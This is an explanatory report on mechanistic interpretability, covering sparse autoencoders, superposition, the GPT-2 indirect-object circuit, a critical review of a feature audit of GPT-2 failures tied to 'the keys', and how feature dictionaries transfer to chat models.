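# Extending feature audits and circuit analysis from GPT-2 to chat models and multi-step agents

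## Features, circuits, chat models and agents

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Developers choose how a network learns, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, and researchers must try to work out afterwards what those numbers mean. This report covers two of their methods. A feature audit compares a model's internal activity on tasks it fails with its activity on tasks it solves, and looks for differences that a person can name. Circuit analysis looks for the parts of the model that compute an answer. Researchers developed much of both methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using tasks that end in one predicted word. Today's language models hold conversations and, as agents, use tools to carry out long tasks, so it matters how much of the older work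 still applies.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at what comes next. To produce a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

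Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation, layer normalisation):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

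The first step is attention. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current one. The second step is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the heads and MLP layers, and researchers can examine what any single component contributed. The values computed during a run are the model's activations.

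### Why neurons mislead, and what a sparse autoencoder does

Interpreting a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Larger parts are no better, because attention heads are also polysemantic and whole layers are too coarse a unit, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

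The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the activations that tends to be active for one describable concept. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This interference matters little if features are rarely active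 together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact condition for superposition: the directions overlap, and a single decoder of a given type can still recover each feature to within a set tolerance.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take three features, red, green and blue, and only two dimensions. Point the features as far apart as possible:

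$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only red is active, at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$. We read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction. Red gives 1, while green and blue give $-\tfrac12$ each. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the two false readings. With red and green both at strength 1, the same procedure gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0, which identifies the right two features but at half their strength. With all three at strength 1, the directions cancel to $(0, 0)$ and the information is lost, so the scheme depends on few features being active at once.

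In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a great many recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $f_i(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. In the version of Bricken and colleagues:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

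Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, fixed at length 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The colours show why the penalty is needed. A dark red, with red alone at $\tfrac13$, lands on the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$, and so does a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at $\tfrac23$. Both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly, but the penalty is $\tfrac13$ for the first and $\tfrac73$ for the second. Training therefore favours the description with fewer active parts, so the SAE gets it wrong if the true colour was salmon pink. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that are present. Some newer designs avoid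 this by keeping only the $k$ strongest features, without penalising their size.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to the residual stream, where a failure audit would later use them. They also scored the features' labels. A language model writes a label for a feature from text that activates it, then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Their features scored better on average than neurons or other decompositions, but the labels are still guesses that vary in quality. Among the first five features of one dictionary, the best label scored 0.57, "legal terms and court case references" scored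 0.19, and one label scored slightly below zero.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even in networks where they had prevented superposition, because a neuron that covers two concepts ambiguously can lower the prediction error more than one that covers a single concept cleanly. SAEs can also find readable features where there is no superposition. A readable feature therefore does not by itself show that the model computes with it, and testing whether it does requires an experiment on the model.

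### GPT-2 small and the sentence about John and Mary

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. It is a base model whose training consisted of predicting the next word, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task that made GPT-2 a standard research subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", and a simple rule for finding it is to choose the name that appears only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that are each a single token.

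Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with some other word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the audit of GPT-2 small's failures that is the starting point here, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. By that standard, the model got 79.7% of 300 prompts right. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures measure different things, and the choice of measure matters because an audit needs a fair number of failures to compare with the successes.

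### Circuits, and ways to test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. More recent work uses features as the nodes of circuits. In either case the claim is causal, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its output from the second. If the logit difference collapses, that head was carrying information the answer depends on. SAE features can be patched in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues took two IOI sentences that differed only in the indirect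 object, "Bob" or "Vanessa", and copied the strengths of selected features from the "Vanessa" run into the "Bob" run in Pythia-410M, another small open model. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the "Vanessa" sentence, and required patching fewer features than principal components, which come from a standard statistical decomposition.

Ablation removes a component or a feature during a run to see whether behaviour changes. The crude way is to zero its output, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they substituted the component's average output over reference sentences. Ablating an SAE feature means subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation. A null result is hard to interpret because other components can compensate for the missing one. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues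 found backup heads that take over copying the name when the usual heads are removed.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to a model's activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Often $v$ is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as those the model refuses and those it answers. If behaviour shifts as predicted, the direction has some influence on it, but the shift may happen through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

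A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on raw activations to predict a label, such as whether the model will get the answer right. Probing does not involve intervening on the model. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Probes take little compute to train, which makes them the natural alternative to a feature dictionary.

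### What changes in chat models and agents

GPT-2 small and IOI became the standard test bed for several reasons. The answer is one token, so it is easy to score. The templates produce the minimal pairs that patching needs, which are prompts that differ in a single respect and line up token by token. The model has only 144 heads to test and runs on a laptop. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded their 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a MacBook. After years of study, there is also a known circuit to check new methods against. This circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 describes its heads and their roles in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

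A chat model, or instruction-tuned model, is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow requests in a chat format. This training changes the activations, so a dictionary learned from the base model may no longer fit them. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during the training, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The input also differs, because a chat template wraps each turn (a message by the user or the model) in special markers that ordinary text does not contain. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a modest model by current standards, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Perhaps the most awkward difference is that the output is usually a paragraph that could have been worded in many acceptable ways, so there is no obvious pair of tokens whose logits to subtract.

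An agent is a model run in a loop. It reads an observation, chooses an action such as a tool call, sees the result, and continues with all of this added to its context. An agent that repairs software might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again, dozens of times. Researchers call the whole record a trajectory. The IOI prompts in the audit were about 15 to 25 tokens long, and GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens in the default configuration documented by Hugging Face, but a trajectory can be far longer. Success or failure is typically determined only once, at the end, while the decisive mistake may lie many steps earlier. Trajectories also don't line up token by token, because one different action changes everything the agent sees afterwards. As Barez and colleagues note, most circuit methods explain the choice of one specific token, and the computations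 behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remain hard to isolate.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi are less concerned about this. They say that moving their audit to instruction-tuned agents requires a real agent task and a GPU, but no change to how activations are logged. They call both changes straightforward but say they have not made them. This seems optimistic, because their audit averages each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. That is a sensible place to look when the next token is the answer, but it is unclear what the corresponding place would be in a fifty-step trajectory. Other parts, like the statistics that compare two groups of runs, may well need little change. Which parts of each method depend on the small setting, and which would work on any model whose activations researchers can read?

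## A feature audit of GPT-2 small, step by step

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features of GPT-2 small that are more active on IOI prompts the model fails than on ones it solves. Their audit is simple enough to follow from the prompts to the final ranking, and they released the code and data. It is also a useful warning, because the most striking feature they found does not seem to explain the failures.

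### From prompts to a table of activations

A script built 300 prompts from four sentence templates, filling in names, one of eight locations and one of eight objects, such as "the keys", "the ball" or "a card". GPT-2 small continued each prompt by three tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and succeeded if the first word was the right name. It succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61.

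The audit's 61 failures are a lot for IOI. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) generated 100,000 prompts in the standard way and counted an error only when the wrong name scored higher than the right one. It found 884 errors, less than 1%. At that rate, 300 prompts would contain two or three failures, too few for any comparison. The audit has more partly because its scoring is stricter and partly because of one object in the prompts.

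For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded the residual stream at layer 8 and passed it through an SAE that Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, released in 2024. It has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the stream, and it gives each feature a strength $f_i(x_t)$ at each token $t$. The audit averages these strengths over the last three tokens of the prompt, where $T$ is the last one:

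$$\bar f_i = \tfrac13\big(f_i(x_{T-2}) + f_i(x_{T-1}) + f_i(x_T)\big)$$

The result is a table with 300 rows and 24,576 columns, which takes up about 28 megabytes. Most of the remaining steps are statistics on this table, which is why the method needs so little compute.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged activations over the last three tokens so that the position just before the answer would dominate, but a plain average gives all three tokens equal weight. If a prompt ends in "gave the keys to", the three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so a feature that only responds to the word "keys" will appear in the table. Recording only the last token would be a stricter test. A feature that marks the keys and is active at "to" would show that attention had carried the information to the position where the model computes its answer. The code allows position-by-position analysis, but the published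 results use only the average.

### Comparing failures with successes

For each feature, the audit compares the mean strength on failed prompts, $m_F$, with the mean on solved prompts, $m_S$. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference in units of the typical spread within the two groups:

$$d = \frac{m_F - m_S}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_F-1)s_F^2 + (n_S-1)s_S^2}{n_F+n_S-2}}$$

Here $n_F = 61$ and $n_S = 239$ are the group sizes, $s_F$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations within each group, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ above 0.8 is large. Welch's $t$ divides the same difference by its standard error, which shrinks as the groups grow, and so measures how surprising the difference would be if it were due to chance:

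$$t = \frac{m_F - m_S}{\sqrt{s_F^2/n_F + s_S^2/n_S}}$$

Feature 17,491 had the largest $d$, at 2.93. Its mean strength was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on solved ones, so the pooled standard deviation was $(10.28 - 0.18)/2.93 \approx 3.4$. Its $t$ was 11.4, so the standard error was about 0.89. Solving the formulas for the pooled standard deviation and the standard error together gives a standard deviation of roughly 6.9 among the failures and 1.7 among the successes. The feature's strength varied so much among the failures because it was active on 42 of them and inactive on the other 19.

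Each $t$ yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had nothing to do with failure. With 24,576 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 1,230 would pass by luck alone. The audit guards against this with the Holm correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{24{,}576 - k + 1}$$

and stops at the first one that is too large. The smallest p-value has to be below about 0.000002, and the bar hardly moves over the next few hundred. More lenient corrections exist, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted few false alarms because a person then reads the label of every feature that passes. In the end 146 features passed, and 105 had a $d$ above 0.8 in size. About 96% of all features had a $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2.

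The Holm correction guards against chance findings but not against confounding, which was possible in this corpus because another property of the prompts was correlated with failure.

### "The keys"

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi split the prompts by object, they found that GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%. Fisher's exact test comparing "the keys" with all other objects gives a p-value of about $9 \times 10^{-33}$.

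Feature 17,491 was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 solved ones, the same counts as for "the keys", and their plot shows it almost inactive on the other objects. Its mean activation over the 61 failures was 10.28, which works out at about 14.9 per active prompt. The same calculation gives about 14.5 for the three solved prompts, so the feature was almost exactly as strong on the keys prompts that the model got right. A column with a 1 for every prompt containing "keys" and a 0 for the rest has a Cohen's $d$ of 2.91, against 2.93 for the feature, so searching for the word would have separated failed prompts from solved ones just as well.

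The feature's label is doubtful too. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, gives it two machine-written labels, "terms related to encryption and security keys" and "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", the second with a score of 96 out of 100. But the website also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, among them "stroke", "chain", "caps", "ring", "stone" and "pad". Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate such tokens with cryptography, but the tokens look much more like the endings of keystroke, keychain, keycaps, keyring, keystone and keypad. The feature probably responds to "key" in a broader sense, or just to the letters. The cryptography label made possible an attractive explanation, that a technical concept interferes with a sentence about two people, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered first and then tested.

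The audit credits its eight objects to the original IOI lists and concludes that the IOI literature wrongly treats them as interchangeable, but one of them, "the keys", seems never to have been on the standard list. Nearly all the templates of Wang and colleagues have "a" before the object, which would produce "a keys". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a later study of circuits that uses the task, lists the objects as ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. If "the keys" was never on the standard list, the finding has little bearing on published IOI results. The effect is real on the audit's own prompts, and it recurred in every set generated for the audit.

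The audit does not establish why the prompts about keys are so hard, but the scoring may be the reason. "Gave a drink to" needs a recipient, whereas "gave the keys to" can easily continue with "the car" or "the house". If GPT-2 small writes "the", the audit records a failure, even if "Mary" still scores higher than "John". A minor finding about feature 10,036 would fit this explanation. The feature's label is about granting or offering something to others, and it is most active on words like "to" and "unto". It averaged 2.75 on solved prompts and 1.19 on failed ones, perhaps because "to" after "the keys" looks less like the "to" of giving. This is a guess, but the released data include the model's answers, and anyone can compare the logits of the two names on the 45 prompts. If the right name usually has the higher logit, the IOI computation is working and there is no fault in it for a feature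 to explain.

### Removing the feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested their first interpretation with three controls. In the most direct, an ablation, they subtracted feature 17,491's contribution from the layer-8 residual stream at every token position and reran the model. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 keys prompts should have risen towards accuracy on the other 255. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

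They conclude only that the simplest causal explanation is wrong. The feature may be a by-product of processing the word "keys", several features may share the causal role, or the damage may happen in an earlier layer. That caution is justified, and this ablation probably could not have settled much.

One reason is redundancy. The next nine features on the list have a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.90, so they separate the two groups almost as well. They also seem to mark the same prompts, because a classifier that uses all ten predicts failure no better than one that uses only the first. After one is removed, later layers could still get the same information from the other nine. However, $d$ measures how cleanly a feature separates the groups, not how much it adds to the residual stream. Feature 17,491 had an average activation of 10.3 on failed prompts, while the other nine had a combined average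 of 7.3. If the SAE's feature directions all have the same length, the ablation removed more than half of what the ten contribute together. The null result is therefore some evidence, but ablating all ten at once would have been more convincing and hardly more work.

The ablation also comes late in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Heads in layers 0 to 6 detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer attention away from it, and name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the remaining name to the output. At least half of the S-inhibition heads have already run before the SAE at layer 8 is applied. If the word "keys" affected those heads, subtracting a feature afterwards would not undo that effect.

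Accuracy can also miss partial effects. If the ablation had closed half the logit gap between the right name and the top-scoring token, the model would still have given the same wrong answer, and accuracy would not have changed. The change in logits would have shown the effect.

Other components can also compensate for a missing one, as the backup heads do. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on for this to happen. They vary the signal in an important component by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer is close to a straight line:

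$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. If the slope is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal even in the unmodified model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the net change is smaller than the signal's real contribution. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed this linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights. An ordinary ablation changes the signal by a single, uncontrolled amount. Counterweights could therefore have hidden part of an improvement in the audit, though they give no reason to think there was one.

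A better test is to change everything the model takes from the object word, and Zhang and colleagues did something close to this. The known 26-head circuit reproduced only 14.2% of GPT-2 small's errors on a set of new prompts. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1%, a gain of 137 errors. They then replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have taken from "snack", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This corrected the name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through those heads.

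So object words can cause IOI errors by a route that researchers can trace. The experiment used an extended circuit instead of the full model, and its errors were cases where the wrong name scored higher than the correct one, so it doesn't show that "the keys" works the same way. But a similar swap, with another object in place of the keys, would have shown Moghadasi and Ghaderi whether information from the word was causing the problem before they looked for a responsible feature.

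### Raw activations and other seeds

The second control was a comparison with a probe. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained logistic regressions to predict failure and tested each one on a held-out fifth of the prompts. Some of the regressions used the features with the largest $d$ as input, and one used the raw residual stream.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
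| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw activations do as well as the top hundred features, and the differences among the best results are well within the variation between test folds. If anything, the comparison favours the features, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked them on all 300 prompts, including those later held out for testing. They conclude that the SAE makes the signal readable but not more predictive. This is one small task, so the result doesn't show how features and probes compare in general.

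A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" catches 42 of the 61 failures with 3 false alarms, which gives an AUC of 0.838. The top feature and the top ten features do no better than this rule. The remaining improvement, up to about 0.93, must come from other differences between the prompts. An audit should probably always include a baseline that uses only the text, since it would have immediately revealed the link between "keys" and failure.

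For the third control, Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of 300 prompts from different random seeds and repeated the audit on each. The model failed 75.0% to 93.3% of the keys prompts in each set, with a mean of 85.2%. The behaviour is therefore stable, although the set they report in detail had the highest failure rate on keys and the lowest overall accuracy. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in that set. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two others, and features 19,149 and 10,960 in one each.

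This is less damaging than it sounds, because in the original set those three features had $d$ values of 2.90, 2.89 and 2.78, so a few different prompts could easily reorder them. The audit kept finding members of the same group, and it would have been fairer to report the group than only its top-ranked member. But the instability does rule out treating the top-ranked feature as *the* feature behind the failures, since someone who started with another seed would have read another label and perhaps explained the failures differently.

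Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated the statistics without the keys prompts. The model solved 236 of the remaining 255 prompts. Only 5 features now passed the Holm correction, compared with 146 before, and the largest $d$ dropped to about 1.4. Some of this decline reflects lost statistical power, since only 19 failures remained. Still, most of the original 146 features apparently passed because of one word, and the audit does not clearly explain the other failures.

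### The claim about chat models and agents

Despite these results, Moghadasi and Ghaderi regard the audit as a general method and say it runs on any model that has an SAE for its residual stream. They suggest applying it to Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned open model from Google, on a small part of either WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, or AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks. They call this extension straightforward but have not tried it.

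They also misstate which dictionaries exist, writing that Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, covers instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models in five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Those sizes belong to the later collection for Gemma 3, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* confirms that this later collection includes the instruction-tuned versions. The original collection (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B and some layers at 27B. Most of its SAEs are for the base models, with a smaller set for a few layers of Gemma 2 9B IT. Anyone who follows the suggestion to use that model can work with those layers, but at any other layer has to check whether a base-model dictionary still fits.

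The claim is probably right about the software, since Welch's $t$ and the Holm correction work on any table of activations from any model. It is less clear that the results would mean much. The IOI prompts differed in so few ways that two researchers could notice that "the keys" correlated with failure. An agent's tasks may differ in subject, length, tools and wording all at once, and any of these could correlate with failure too. Evidence that the extension is straightforward has to come from chat models and agents themselves.

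## Feature dictionaries for chat models

A feature audit can only find features that are in its dictionary, so an audit of a chat model needs a dictionary that fits the chat model's activations. One option is to reuse the base model's dictionary. This requires no training if someone has already released one, but the fit may be poor, and a feature's old label may not describe what it does in the chat model. The other option is to train a new dictionary on the chat model, which means running the model on millions or billions of tokens, storing the activations and fitting a dictionary for every layer of interest. Much recent work combines the two by training the base model's dictionary a little further on the chat model.

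### Reusing the base model's dictionary

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers tested reuse on three small open models that have both a base and a chat version: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first generation of Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on the same general text. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model, which means that they replaced the activation at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers run on the replacement. If the reconstruction lacks something the model needs, the model predicts text less well. The usual measure is the loss, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

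$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t$$

The chat version of Mistral had a loss of 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with the chat SAE and 1.80 with the base SAE. The increases of 0.08 and 0.10 correspond to drops of about 8% and 10% in the geometric mean probability of the correct token. In Qwen, the base SAE increased the loss by less than the chat SAE did (0.24 against 0.43). The researchers concluded that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models.

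The reconstructions themselves were less impressive. The standard measure is explained variance, where $\bar x$ is the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction explains 100% of the variance in a model's activations, always guessing the average explains 0%, and anything worse scores below zero. On Mistral's chat version, the base SAE explained 61% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 69%. On Qwen, they explained 59% and 76%. An audit compares feature strengths, so a dictionary that preserves the model's predictions but reconstructs its activations inaccurately could still miss differences between failed and successful runs.

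The base SAE failed to transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2B. It raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, close to the 12.45 that results from zeroing the activation, while the chat SAE raised it only to 3.19. This is probably because the weights of this model's base and chat versions differ far more than usual.

Transfer also failed on rare activations of extreme size. They occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and, in Mistral, newlines. The figures above exclude them; with them included, the base SAE raised Mistral's loss by 0.14 and explained only 32% of the variance. Chat templates contain many markers and newlines, so an auditor cannot simply discard such tokens.

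These tests used general text without chat formatting. When Mistral's chat version answered about 50 instructions, its loss on its own answers was 0.16. The loss rose to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE, so the typical probability of the next token fell from 85% to 63% and 61%, respectively. The two SAEs again performed similarly, but both did poorly, and neither had been trained on conversations.

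The researchers found that a little extra training let Mistral's base SAE handle the extreme activations. They trained it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, whereas training an SAE from scratch took 800 million. With the extreme activations included, it then explained 65% of the variance, against 69% for the SAE trained from scratch. They did not check whether the further-trained SAE's features were equally readable.

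The problem persists in a more recent model. According to the Hugging Face model card *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, publicly available SAEs for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B fail on the chat version at all three layers tested, with explained variances of −1,008, −268 and −69. A few enormous activations could produce such values. Further training on the chat model raised the explained variance to between 0.81 and 0.87. Anyone reusing a dictionary should therefore measure its fit first, which takes minutes.

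### Features that change their role

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely, on six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three layers in each. Giving the base model conversations instead of general text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, although the chat SAEs had seen only a quarter as many tokens. Qwen2.5 was barely affected, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its base models' training data.

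The obvious explanation for successful transfer is that chat training hardly changes the activations. To test it, they ran the same general text through both versions of each model and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

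The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE captured part of the difference in the chat activations. It used a different set of features for them than for the base model's activations. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

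Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" to describe how chat training changes when each feature direction is active, even though the directions remain useful. In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, features that became active on harmful requests after chat training also influenced whether the model refused.

The evidence for drift is good, but it doesn't rule out new features. Some of the low overlap comes from how the tokens were selected, since activations that point in different directions usually activate different features. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means the SAE's squared error was about a third to two-thirds as large as the difference between the two models. That error would include anything chat training added that the base dictionary cannot express.

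Drift matters for an audit mainly because it can make feature labels wrong. The labels in a base dictionary come from text that activated each feature in the base model. If a feature has since taken on another role, an auditor who trusts its label will explain the failure wrongly, even if the statistics are sound. Writing new labels from the chat model's transcripts would be safer, at least for the features that pass the test. This takes little work, because only a small fraction of the dictionary passes.

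### Features found only in the chat model

A base dictionary cannot contain a concept that only the chat model has. Crosscoders offer a way to look for such concepts. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version gives each feature one strength $f_j$, shared by the two models, and two directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

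If the base direction shrinks to zero length during training, the feature seems to be useful only for the chat model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this test in 2024. However, the standard training loss can produce the same pattern for concepts that both models have, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. The trouble comes from its sparsity penalty:

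$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

One error is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and that $\lambda = 0.4$. For a true contribution $c$, training looks for the reconstructed contribution $s$ that minimises

$$(c - s)^2 + 0.4\,s$$

The best choice is $s = c - 0.2$, or zero if $c$ is below 0.2. The chat model's contribution becomes 0.8 and the base model's becomes 0, so the feature looks chat-only even though the base model also has a weaker version of it.

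The other error, latent decoupling, happens because sharing a feature between the models does not lower the penalty. If a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models, one shared feature adds $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$ to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add $1 + 1 = 2$. Training may therefore split the concept into a base-only and a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

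To find the false cases, they developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they looked for the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution that best fits some target $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

If the target is the base model's reconstruction error, a large $\beta$ means the concept was present in the base model but the crosscoder left it out. If the target is the base model's reconstruction, a large $\beta$ suggests that other features already represent the concept. They divided each $\beta$ by the corresponding value for the chat model and counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the reconstruction.

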